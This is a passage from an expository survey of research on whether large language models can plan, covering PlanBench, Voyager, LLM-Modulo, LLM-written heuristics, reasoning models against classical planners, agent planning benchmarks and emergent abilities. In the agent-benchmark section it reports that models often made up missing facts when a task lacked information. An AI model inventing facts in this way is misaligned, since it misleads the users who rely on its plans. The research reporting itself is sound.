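All the methods so far use GPT-4 again for every new problem. Silver, Dan and colleagues (2023) instead asked it for a Python program that would solve any problem in a domain (*Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models*). They gave GPT-4 the domain's rules in PDDL and two small example problems. It first summarised the domain in words, then proposed a strategy, and finally wrote the program. They also told it in the prompt that a simple strategy without search existed, which is a substantial hint.

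A debugging loop then runs the program on a few training problems, usually ten. GPT-4 gets a report if the program crashes, runs for more than 30 seconds, writes an action in the wrong form or returns a plan that VAL rejects. It has up to four chances to fix the code. The program then has to solve 30 new, mostly much larger problems without further help from GPT-4. Silver and colleagues repeated the whole process ten times per domain.

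| Domain and task | GPT-4 | GPT-4 without debugging | GPT-4 without meaningful names | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery: take newspapers from a base to several places | 90% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Forest: cross a landscape with hills and water | 100% | 62% | 11% | 32% |
| Gripper: carry balls between rooms | 90% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Ferry: ship cars between islands, one at a time | 80% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
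| Heavy: stack items in a box, heaviest at the bottom | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Spanner: collect spanners and tighten nuts in a one-way corridor | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Miconic: move passengers by lift in several buildings | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A program nearly always solved either all 30 problems or none, so 90% means that nine of the ten programs worked. Each percentage is therefore based on ten attempts, not 300.

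GPT-4's planning here consisted of finding the method, which the finished program carries out without searching or consulting a language model. In Delivery, the program loops over the places that need a newspaper, each time picking up a paper, going there, delivering it and returning to the base. GPT-4 wrote programs like this for problems with 70 to 100 objects, although it had trouble stacking five blocks when it had to list the actions itself. A loop repeats the same few steps as often as necessary, so a longer problem doesn't create more chances for error in the program.

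Heavy is the most informative domain because Silver and colleagues invented it, so GPT-4 cannot have seen it in training. The program is given only pairwise comparisons of weight and has to work out from them which item goes in first. GPT-4's solution repeatedly picks an item that no remaining item outweighs. PG3, a specialised system for this kind of task, solved every problem in the other six domains but none in Heavy, because it can't express the idea of the heaviest item overall. GPT-4 scored 100% in Heavy even when it wrote the code without first writing a summary and strategy. In Ferry, skipping those steps cut its score from 80% to 20%.

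GPT-4 failed because it overlooked facts that the rules imply but don't state. In Spanner, it assumed that the worker could walk back for more spanners, but the corridor only leads one way. In Miconic, it often missed that there were several buildings, each with its own lift. A person also has to infer this, by noticing that some floors are neither above nor below each other.

Removing the names had almost the same effect as in Mystery Blocksworld. When Silver and colleagues replaced them with neutral labels such as "predicate1" and "operator1", GPT-4's average over the seven domains fell from 62% to 4%, even though these labels should be less confusing than Mystery Blocksworld's "feast" and "succumb". GPT-4 still depended on familiar words when it wrote code, although the few programs that worked without them suggest that the dependence was not total.

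GPT-3.5 succeeded only in Forest, where following a marked trail is enough. Its programs had many kinds of errors, and debugging did not seem to help. It could write a single short function from a description, but here it also had to work out what the function should do.

All seven domains are simple enough for a person to write the program by hand. Some planning problems have no simple strategy, so a planner still has to search for a solution. GPT-4 recognised this for Sokoban, a well-known puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze, but not for Slitherlink, a less familiar puzzle.

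### Planning in Minecraft

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used code for planning in a much less tidy setting, the video game Minecraft. Players gather materials and turn them into tools, and better tools give access to rarer materials. Voyager plays the game using GPT-4 with no further training. GPT-4 is given a text description of the player's surroundings and possessions and proposes the next task, such as making a stone shovel. It then writes a program for the task using ready-made commands for actions such as mining and crafting. If the program fails, the game returns a message (for instance, that two more planks are needed) and GPT-4 revises the code. Programs that work are saved in a library, and later programs can call them.

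This arrangement leaves the choice of goals and the order of actions to GPT-4. In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager obtained 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other LLM-based methods that Wang and colleagues adapted to the game. Voyager was also the only method to make a diamond tool, though only in one of three runs.

Voyager obtained 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the programs as when GPT-3.5 did. Only the code-writing model changed, and GPT-4 proposed the tasks in both cases, so the gap reflects GPT-4's advantage in programming more than any advantage in choosing goals. The order of goals also mattered, since choosing tasks at random cut the number of items by 93%.

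Voyager uses a second copy of GPT-4, rather than an independent checker, to decide whether a task is complete. Removing it cut the number of items discovered by 73%. This judgement is much easier than judging plans, which GPT-4 does poorly, because the second copy is told what the player now owns and doesn't have to predict the effects of a plan. It still made mistakes, and once failed to recognise spider string as evidence that the player had beaten a spider. GPT-4 also proposed impossible tasks, such as making a copper sword, which doesn't exist in the game. Such errors do little harm in Minecraft, because the player can usually try something else.

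### Who earns the credit?

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general version of the loop with VAL. An LLM suggests plans, and outside critics each check one requirement, such as the order of actions, the timing or the budget. A controller combines the problems they find into the next prompt, and the user receives a plan only when every critic responsible for correctness has accepted it.

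They argue that an LLM can't be doing the search that planning requires, because it spends the same amount of computation on each token however hard the problem is. But it encodes a lot of information about what actions exist and how people usually carry out tasks, which makes it useful for suggesting plans even though it judges them poorly. If the critics are sound, meaning that they never accept an invalid plan, the LLM's mistakes can waste time but can't end up in an accepted plan. The system may still fail to find any plan, because it relies on the LLM to eventually suggest a good one.

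The critics have to be external because GPT-4 was bad at criticising its own answers. Kambhampati and colleagues cite their group's experiments on graph colouring, a puzzle in which connected points must have different colours. GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at producing them. Letting it review its own answers lowered its score, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and then gave a wrong one.

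They also tried the proposal on the TravelPlanner requests, with critics for conditions such as the budget and the variety of attractions. Within ten rounds, GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate rose to six times the earlier best of 0.7%, but about 96% of its plans still failed.

One objection is that the checker deserves the credit, and that anyone with a complete formal model of a problem could give it to a classical planner instead of using an LLM. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a planner may need orders of magnitude less computation on the problems it can solve. But they argue that planners can take only problems that fit their formal language, whereas critics can each check one aspect of a problem that nobody has fully modelled. They compare this to NASA mission planning, where specialists review a draft and confirm that they have no objection from their own point of view.

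This is a good argument that LLMs are useful, but it does not settle whether GPT-4 was planning. Mystery Blocksworld offers better evidence. VAL checked the same kind of problem by the same rules there, but GPT-4 rescued 5 plans, compared with 41 in ordinary Blocksworld. The checker alone therefore can't explain the 41, and GPT-4's suggestions must have been good. They were good mainly when the words were familiar, which supports Kambhampati and colleagues' view of GPT-4 as a source of approximate knowledge. In the tests with LPG and Fast Downward, by contrast, those programs did the planning.

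Silver and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the claim that LLMs cannot plan by themselves. VAL and Python's error messages helped GPT-4 debug its programs, but neither could have supplied the strategy for a domain as new as Heavy. GPT-4 probably just recognised Heavy as a sorting problem, having seen many sorting programs in its training data, but a human programmer would solve it in the same way. Much of the disagreement is about whether "planning" means searching through possible actions or finding any method that reliably produces a valid plan. GPT-4 was poor at searching but fairly good at finding methods for simple domains with meaningful names.

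Sel, Jia and Jin (2025) object in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* that all these loops take a lot of computation and careful design. They report that a better prompting method, AoT+, lets LLMs beat human baselines on planning tests without outside feedback.

### Letting the model guide the search

Later work combines program writing with a classical planner and uses the LLM only once per domain, to write the planner's heuristic. Most planners rely on a heuristic, a function that estimates how many actions separate a state from the goal, and keep exploring from whichever state has the lowest estimate. A poor heuristic slows the search but can't make the final plan invalid, because the planner itself applies the rules.

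Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, had LLMs write such functions in Python. The prompt contains the domain's rules, two example problems and sample heuristics for two other domains. The model writes 25 candidates, and the researchers test the one that solves the most training problems. For Blocksworld, the winning function from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, adds 1 for every misplaced block and 2 for each block on top of it. If A is on B and the goal is to have B on A, block B contributes 3. The shortest plan takes four actions, so the estimate is rough but can still guide the search towards the goal.

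The test had 720 problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 488 blocks. All the planners in the table used the same basic search method.

| Source of the heuristic | Planner's language | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Python | 373 |
| Best specialised learning method | C++ | 371 |
| Best standard heuristic | C++ | 324 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Python | 296 |
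| DeepSeek V3 | Python | 283 |
| FF, a widely used standard heuristic | Python | 243 |

DeepSeek R1's result is impressive because Python runs far more slowly than C++. Even the functions from Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3, which are not reasoning models, beat FF in the same Python planner. The advantage varied by domain. DeepSeek R1's heuristic solved 66 of the 90 Blocksworld problems but only 4 of 90 in Floortile, where the best standard heuristic solved 14. The experiments cost about $7 in total.

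*Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) applies the same idea to problems with numerical quantities, some of them hard to write in PDDL, and its method often matches the best specialised planners. Corrêa and colleagues did not test GPT-4, so we can't tell from their results whether it could have written equally good heuristics in 2023.

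## Was poor planning a limit of language models or of that generation?

GPT-4's weakness at planning was mostly a limit of its generation. By 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved slightly more of a set of new, hard planning problems than any of three leading classical planners, and it solved nearly as many when random strings replaced all the names. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a reasoning model, trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. LLMs without such training still planned badly in tests from 2025 and 2026, so a model's training has mattered more than its release date.

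### The argument that LLMs cannot plan

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher in the Arizona State University group, made the sceptical case in *Can LLMs Really Reason and Plan?*, a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM. He saw nothing in the training or use of LLMs to suggest that they can do principled reasoning, which often requires a hard search through possibilities. He called what they do "universal approximate retrieval", piecing together an answer from patterns in vast amounts of text. He compared this to answering the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates to hear it had to think, but a good answer now mostly shows that someone has studied lists of interview questions.

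On this account, GPT-4 solved a third of the Blocksworld problems by retrieval, and its score collapsed on the renamed versions because it had no other method. Kambhampati accepted that training on many solved planning problems might raise a model's scores, but he would count that as turning planning into retrieval. Higher scores on familiar problems therefore can't refute his view. A fair test needs new problems whose names don't hint at the solution.

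Kambhampati and colleagues illustrate his other argument, about the fixed amount of computation per token, with a yes-or-no question about whether a theorem follows from a set of logical statements. No program can settle every such question, and some take an extremely long time, but an LLM that has to answer in one word spends no longer on hard questions than on easy ones. The researchers exclude step-by-step prompting and training because, they argue, these change the task.

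Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, argued more broadly in a 2024 blog post that LLMs can't simulate the future. In one example, GPT-4 failed to change one number on the left of 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 to make the total 106. A person finds the answer, changing the 4 to a 6, by working out in advance what a change would do. Newport concluded that LLMs would never achieve "true planning", however large they were or however much they were trained, because information passes through the network in one direction, without loops. He expected progress to come from combining them with separate planning programs.

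A reader commenting on the post objected that this describes only how the network produces a single token. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next, which creates a loop. The objection is correct, and it weakens Kambhampati's second argument, because a model can do more computation by writing more tokens. But a model may not use the loop well. GPT-4 had the same loop, and making it write out every state hardly raised its Blocksworld score.

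### How training could add the search

A model that writes at length before answering can try an action, record the new state, find that the next step is impossible and go back. This is a form of search, and reinforcement learning is one way to teach it. In the basic procedure described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, the model makes many attempts at a problem, and an outside check, such as an answer key, unit tests or a proof checker, marks each one. Training then makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. A similar early method, STaR (2022), had a model write explanations and trained it on those that led to correct answers.

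Training that rewards correct answers differs from the training that Kambhampati dismissed, because nobody gives the model a finished plan to copy. If backtracking from dead ends produces more correct answers, training strengthens that habit, which could also help with unfamiliar problems. Outside programs that sample many answers and choose among them can also improve results. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) raises the possibility that these programs help only because the model is undertrained, and that more training could make them unnecessary.

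Rewarding success doesn't always have this effect. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) describes a small model (1.7 billion parameters) that did well in the planning domains it had trained on. In two new domains, neither the basic version nor any variant produced a valid plan for any of 500 problems. Their plans rarely broke a precondition, but they looped without getting closer to the goal. Kambhampati's account predicts this result, though one small model is weak evidence about what larger ones can learn.

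### o1 on PlanBench

Valmeekam and colleagues gave the 600 PlanBench problems to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within a week of its release in September 2024. The table shows how many problems each program solved without an example in the prompt. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, had the best plain Blocksworld score of any non-reasoning model.

| Program | Plain names | Misleading names | Random names |
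|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | not tested |
| o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model | 340 | 115 | not tested |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | 224 |
| Fast Downward, a classical planner | 600 | 600 | 600 |

With plain names, o1-preview solved 98% of the problems, well above the 78% solved by human participants in the earlier study. Its scores on the renamed problems are stronger evidence against retrieval, because no earlier model had reached 5% on them. Valmeekam and colleagues also generated a new set of random names in case o1's training data had included the misleading ones. With misleading names, adding a solved example to the prompt raised the number of problems GPT-4 solved from 1 to 26 but lowered o1-preview's from 317 to 247. GPT-4 had often copied the example's pattern, while o1-preview evidently didn't need an example.

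But o1-preview still solved only a little over half as many problems when the names were misleading, and it did poorly on larger problems. Valmeekam and colleagues gave it 110 plain problems with 6 to 20 blocks, each needing at least 20 steps, and it solved only 26, mostly ones that needed fewer than 28 steps. The length of its reasoning levelled off on harder problems, so OpenAI may have capped it in this early version, which would have lowered the scores.

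o1-preview also struggled to recognise unsolvable problems. Valmeekam and colleagues added an impossible condition to the goals of 100 Blocksworld problems, and o1-preview identified 27 of them as unsolvable. It gave an empty plan for 19 and a full plan, which was bound to be wrong, for the other 54. With random names, it recognised only 16% and also wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible. Earlier models had almost never declared any problem unsolvable, so the 27% was progress, but wrongly rejecting solvable problems was a new kind of error.

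o1-preview was also expensive, costing $42.12 per hundred problems compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. It took an average of 40 seconds on a plain problem and 111 seconds on one with random names. Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second on a personal computer for either kind of problem.

OpenAI had not explained in detail how o1 worked, so Valmeekam and colleagues guessed that it resembled AlphaGo, the program that learned to play Go, but with reasoning steps in place of moves. They classed o1 as a new kind of system, a "large reasoning model", and still held that LLMs can't plan.

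In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) compared nine models on 93 problems from planning competitions held between 2000 and 2014, and found less benefit from reasoning. The best two, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, each solved 59 problems (63.4%). Claude solved 54 without extended thinking. Goebel and Zips suspected that models might have recalled some solutions, especially in a domain about lifts, where non-reasoning models also did well. The problems had been public for at least a decade, so this test can't separate recall from planning.

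### A comparison on 360 new problems

Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp, who also tested the LLM-written heuristics, addressed that weakness in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. The paper was first published in November 2025 and has since been revised to include newer models. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. These problems are far harder than those in PlanBench. The Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with PlanBench's maximum of five, and some need more than a thousand steps.

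Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools. The prompt contained the rules and the problem in PDDL, a checklist of common mistakes, and solved examples from two other domains, so the model couldn't just adapt an example plan. VAL checked every answer. The classical planners each had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. For the renamed version, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp replaced every action, fact and object name with a random string.

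| Program | Ordinary names (of 360) | Random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 version | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar, a 2023 competition winner | 227 | 227 |
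| Scorpion Maidu, a 2023 competition winner | 234 | 234 |

The table has no score for the original GPT-4. GPT-4.1 is a later model, released in April 2025, so its 20 successes are only a rough guide to how GPT-4 would have done. The difficulty of the problems may also help explain GPT-3.5's zero, because models of that family had solved up to 9% of the small Blocksworld problems.

GPT-4.1 came out seven months after o1-preview but solved none of the renamed problems, so release date can't explain the difference. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp attribute GPT-5's much higher score mainly to its training for reasoning. That is likely, although OpenAI probably also changed other things between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

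Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu was only 11 problems, and it came from a few domains:

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names | Did Gemini recognise the renamed domain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | yes |
| Floortile | 21 | 25 | 18 | yes |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 | yes |
| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 | yes |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches for children, some with allergies) | 23 | 44 | 40 | no |
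| Miconic | 45 | 36 | 35 | no |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | no |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 44 | no |

Gemini did best in Childsnack and Spanner, where a plan repeats a few short patterns many times. Without those two domains, Scorpion Maidu would lead 181 to 156. Scores from single attempts also vary by chance. Gemini solved four more Transport problems with random names than with ordinary ones, although random names are unlikely to be more helpful. The two programs are therefore roughly equal overall, with different strengths.

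GPT-4's programs for the Spanner domain had nearly always failed, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each produced correct plans for all 45 new Spanner problems.

### Could this still be recall?

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp read Gemini's written reasoning to check whether it had recognised the renamed domains from their structure. Gemini often identified Sokoban, for instance, from the pattern of pushing boxes around a grid. It consistently recognised four of the eight domains and never named the other four.

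Gemini lost 7 of 141 problems in the four domains it didn't recognise, and a net 7 of 104 in the domains it did. If recognition explained the high scores, it should have lost many more in the domains it didn't recognise. Memory may still have helped, since a model could use a familiar structure without naming it. But the problems themselves were new, so stored plans could hardly explain the result.

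Gemini may still have recalled methods. In Blocksworld, it often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from the bottom up. This well-known method always works and needs almost no search. However, the model has to keep track of hundreds of blocks while carrying it out, and GPT-4 often lost track of five. Success in Blocksworld is therefore better evidence that reasoning models can reliably follow a long procedure than that they search. Sokoban requires more looking ahead, because a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Gemini solved 15 Sokoban problems, and Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

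*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, 2026) finds some support for each of two explanations for reasoning models' success in Blocksworld. The models may simulate an algorithm step by step in their written reasoning, or they may have learned a kind of internal map of how the possible arrangements of blocks connect. If the second explanation is right, some of the planning happens without visible search.

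These results refute Newport's prediction, which covered any amount of training. DeepSeek R1 is a good test because its developer has published the trained network. Like GPT-4, R1 writes one token at a time, and it solved 93 renamed problems without a separate planning program.

The argument about fixed computation fails for a related reason. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning for renamed problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. The computation per token stayed the same, but the model could use more tokens on a harder problem. Kambhampati's claim about retrieval also looks wrong for the best reasoning models, unless "retrieval" includes learning a general method and applying it correctly to new cases. The claim is still fairly accurate for GPT-4 and other non-reasoning models. If "LLM" refers only to those models, "LLMs can't plan" is still a defensible summary of the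 hard and renamed tests, but it is no longer a claim about what language models can become.

### Scores of newer models on PlanBench

By 2026, some models could solve almost all of PlanBench without help, while others still did badly. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a system in which LLMs write PDDL for a classical planner, described in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*. They also tested the models alone, and a later version of their work includes these results:

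| PlanBench problems, model alone | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Depots (moving and stacking crates) | 21.3% | 99.2% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 96.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3% | 97.0% |
| Logistics with misleading names | 7.3% | 97.5% |

GPT-5.4's score on Mystery Blocksworld is lower than o1-preview's 52.8% from 2024, and the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% over the four sets. Users can adjust how much extended reasoning GPT-5.4 does, and it may have run with little or none, so these figures probably understate what it can do. When it wrote PDDL for a classical planner instead, it scored between 90% and 100%.

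The scoring was less reliable than VAL's, because GPT-5-mini judged whether each plan matched a reference answer. When La Malfa and colleagues had it judge the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the PlanBench scores varied by 6 to 10 percentage points. That variation is too small to explain the gap between the two models, but it makes small differences in score meaningless.

Models that can do harder tasks can also fail at a simple one. *SokoBench* (2026) reduces Sokoban to pushing one box along a corridor, where the main difficulty is keeping count of the steps. La Malfa and colleagues measured success rates of 34% for GPT-5 and 76% for Gemini 3 Flash in corridors 90 to 100 squares long. When Gemini handed the search to a planner, its success rate fell to 68%, so using a planner doesn't always help.

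### What still holds of the sceptical case

Kambhampati was right that clever prompting would not turn a non-reasoning model into a dependable planner. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) tested four non-reasoning models on 50 tasks written in English and checked the answers against a hidden PDDL version of each task. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, solved 23 of the 40 solvable tasks with a direct prompt and 31 when it first reasoned step by step. With so few tasks, that gain could be due to chance. With Tree of Thoughts, which used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct prompt, GPT-4o solved only 17 tasks.

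The models did worse when they carried out their plans one action at a time. GPT-4o's best result fell to 16 of 40, although it could have made a complete plan and then followed it. An impossible action ended the attempt, but the models checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions. Across all methods, they recognised an unsolvable task in 32 of 360 attempts.

Extra conditions make planning harder still. *LexiCon* (2025) adds requirements about what must happen during a plan and when. With a single added requirement, GPT-4.1 produced valid plans for 16% of Blocksworld problems, 3% of Logistics problems and none of the Sokoban problems.

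Even the best reasoning models can't guarantee that their plans are valid, or that they will find a valid plan whenever one exists. The plan validator VAL can reject invalid plans, but only if someone has written down the rules. This kind of checking is the part of Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo proposal that has held up best. Rejecting a plan doesn't show that the problem has no solution, though some classical planning methods can prove that no plan exists.

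Lower computing requirements remain a strong argument for classical planners. In the comparison by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, the planners ran on one processor core and usually solved a problem within seconds. DeepSeek R1 alone needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory.

The comparison also accepted any valid plan, however long. It did not test optimal planning (finding the best plan by a measure such as length), temporal planning (where actions take time and may overlap) or numeric planning (with quantities such as fuel). Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp think that classical planners still have a decisive advantage in optimal planning. Bohnet has since found that reasoning models come very close to the shortest possible plans in Blocksworld, even when names are meaningless, and do better than LAMA on complex problems with many goals. But this result covers only one domain, and LAMA doesn't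 guarantee the shortest plans.

### Plans that use tools

Many LLMs now work as agents, which use search engines and other software to complete tasks. Their instructions are usually less complete than a PDDL file. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 4,209 such cases in *Agent Planning Benchmark*. In some, the model had to write the whole plan before acting. In others, it saw the results of earlier steps and chose only the next one to three actions.

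| Result | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct complete plans | 19.5% | 64.1% | 71.3% | 74.5% |
| Correct next steps | 57.6% | 77.3% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| Unsolvable tasks refused, information missing | 39% | 19% | 43% | 40% |
| Unsolvable tasks refused, necessary tool missing | 30% | 16% | 65% | 75% |

The newer models improved on GPT-4o much more at writing complete plans than at choosing the next step, but their complete plans were still easy to disrupt. When Sun and colleagues added between two and ten tools that looked relevant but weren't, GPT-5's rate of correct complete plans on the affected tasks fell from 77.3% to 55.4%, while its rate of correct next steps fell from 85.3% to 78.7%. A complete plan offers more opportunities to choose a wrong tool, and the model gets no feedback before the mistake affects later steps.

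The models noticed openly contradictory instructions much more often than missing information. GPT-5 refused 80% of the tasks with contradictions but only 40% of those that lacked a necessary fact, and models often made up the missing fact. Classical planning tests never reveal this weakness, because their problem files contain every relevant fact. When a tool stopped working, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro switched to a suitable replacement a little over three-quarters of the time.

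Sun and colleagues also had six open models review their own answers, which Kambhampati and colleagues had argued could not help. When the models were given a list of common error types, review raised the share of correct complete plans for all six, by 13 to 29 percentage points. Without the list, the gains were small, and one model got worse. When the models had to give only the next step, review mostly made their answers worse. Qwen3-VL-235B, for example, fell from 78% to 67% correct without the list. Self-criticism can therefore improve a long plan when the model is given common errors to check for, but it can also lead the model to abandon a correct decision.

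These results are less certain than those from VAL because another LLM judged the plans. Sun and colleagues also carried out some plans in two simulated settings, after revising them with criticism from Gemini 3 Pro. The revised plans worked somewhat better for all three models tested. In one setting, a customer-service simulation, revision raised the share of GPT-4o's plans judged correct from 35% to 65.5%, but GPT-4o's average score for completing the tasks rose only from 0.56 to 0.63.

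## Were the abilities absent before, or too weak to measure?

In coding, smaller models mostly had a weak form of the ability, which grew steadily with training. OpenAI forecast most of GPT-4's HumanEval results from much smaller models, but only for problems that those models sometimes solved. There is less evidence on planning, because OpenAI published no such forecast and the usual tests give no credit for a plan that is nearly right, so a model can score zero and still have a good deal of partial ability.

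### What counts as an emergent ability

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They measure size by training compute or number of parameters. The score stays close to random guessing over a wide range of sizes and then climbs well above it. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the climb.

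In one of their examples, a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, as did Google's LaMDA models up to 68 billion parameters. Another example tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and Brown and colleagues suspected that its design or training method was the cause. Google's PaLM later passed the test with 540 billion parameters and no major change of design, so GPT-3's failure was weak evidence about what such models could learn.

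Wei and colleagues also count a technique as emergent if it helps only large models. For example, prompting for intermediate steps worked better than ordinary prompting only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more.

The definition fits GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 poorly because it compares models that differ mainly in size, and OpenAI also changed the training data between generations. The question behind it still applies: did the earlier models lack these abilities, or did the tests fail to detect them?

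### How steady gains can look sudden

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, blame the scoring for most of the reported jumps. They start from the finding that a model's error at predicting the next token usually falls smoothly as the model grows. For illustration, they assume that this error, the cross-entropy loss, follows (*N*/*c*)^α, where *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is a positive constant and α is a negative one. The chance of getting one token right is then

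*p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α),

which rises gradually towards 1. If an answer has *L* tokens, all of them must be right, and errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is about *p*^*L*. The expected number of wrong tokens is about *L*(1 − *p*). Suppose a larger model raises *p* from 0.75 to 0.90 on a ten-token answer. The number of wrong tokens falls from 2.5 to 1, but the share of perfect answers jumps from 5.6% to 34.9%.

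Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 and InstructGPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When only a perfect answer counted, scores on longer answers rose abruptly with model size. When they instead counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs showed steady improvement with size. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model gave perfect answers more often than chance, but too rarely for the original, smaller tests to detect.

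A larger comparison used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified there appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the reference answer. The other, for multiple-choice questions, gives a point only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option, so a tiny change in probability can change the score from zero to one. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities were from the right answer.

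Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability small models assigned to the right answers rose with model size while their scores stayed flat. They considered this an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where there are no long answers to get wrong. The multiple-choice results largely answer that objection. Their other objection, that a smooth loss curve doesn't predict the size at which the score will rise, has held up better. One reason, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), is that a multiple-choice score also depends on how much probability the model gives to each wrong option.

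Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the earlier reports of emergent abilities in language models may well be products of the analysis. They do not claim that language models can never have such abilities.

### Counting the steps of a plan

A plan validator also scores all or nothing, so the same calculation works for plans. If each step is right with probability *p*, a plan of *L* steps succeeds with probability of about *p*^*L*:

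| Chance that each step is right | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 75% | 56.3% | 23.7% | 5.6% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 81% | 59.0% | 34.9% | 12.2% |
| 99% | 98.0% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 81.8% |

The ten-step figures of 5.6% and 34.9% happen to be close to the Blocksworld scores of ChatGPT and GPT-4. They illustrate the argument and are not fitted to any model's results. Nobody has shown that GPT-4 got 90% of its steps right.

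Some of the earlier results follow this pattern. On TravelPlanner, GPT-4 Turbo met individual common-sense conditions only modestly more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it met all of them in more than five times as many plans. Codex's success rate also fell with each operation added to a chain.

How capable GPT-3.5 appears therefore depends on the difficulty of the test. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 12 of 20 three-block problems when a solver reported its errors, ChatGPT solved 6% of the PlanBench Blocksworld problems in one attempt, and a 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo solved none of 360 much larger problems. These tests also differ in feedback and model version. Within the solver test alone, GPT-4 solved 19 three-block problems and GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 12, while with six blocks GPT-4 solved 9 and GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 1. The six-block ratio is very rough because there were so few problems, but GPT-4's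 lead looks much larger on the harder set.

A model can also score zero and still have more ability than one might expect. With random names and no example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved none of 600 Blocksworld problems, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.5%. A model that got each step right 59% of the time, independently of the other steps, would reach that rate on ten-step plans. Adding one example to the prompt raised GPT-4's score to 12 of 600, so the ability was not absent.

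The formula is less useful for explaining why renaming lowered GPT-4's score so much, since the renamed problems take the same number of steps. GPT-4 solved 210 problems with the original names but only one when the names were misleading. For ten-step plans, its reliability would have to drop from about 90% per step to about 53% to produce that result, and the formula doesn't explain why it would drop. GPT-4's dependence on familiar words was a separate weakness, which partial credit would not have removed.

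### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

If an ability grows smoothly, developers should be able to forecast it. OpenAI tried this while training GPT-4. It measured HumanEval pass rates for smaller models that had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and extrapolated from them with the equation

−E[log(pass rate)] = α · *C*^(−*k*).

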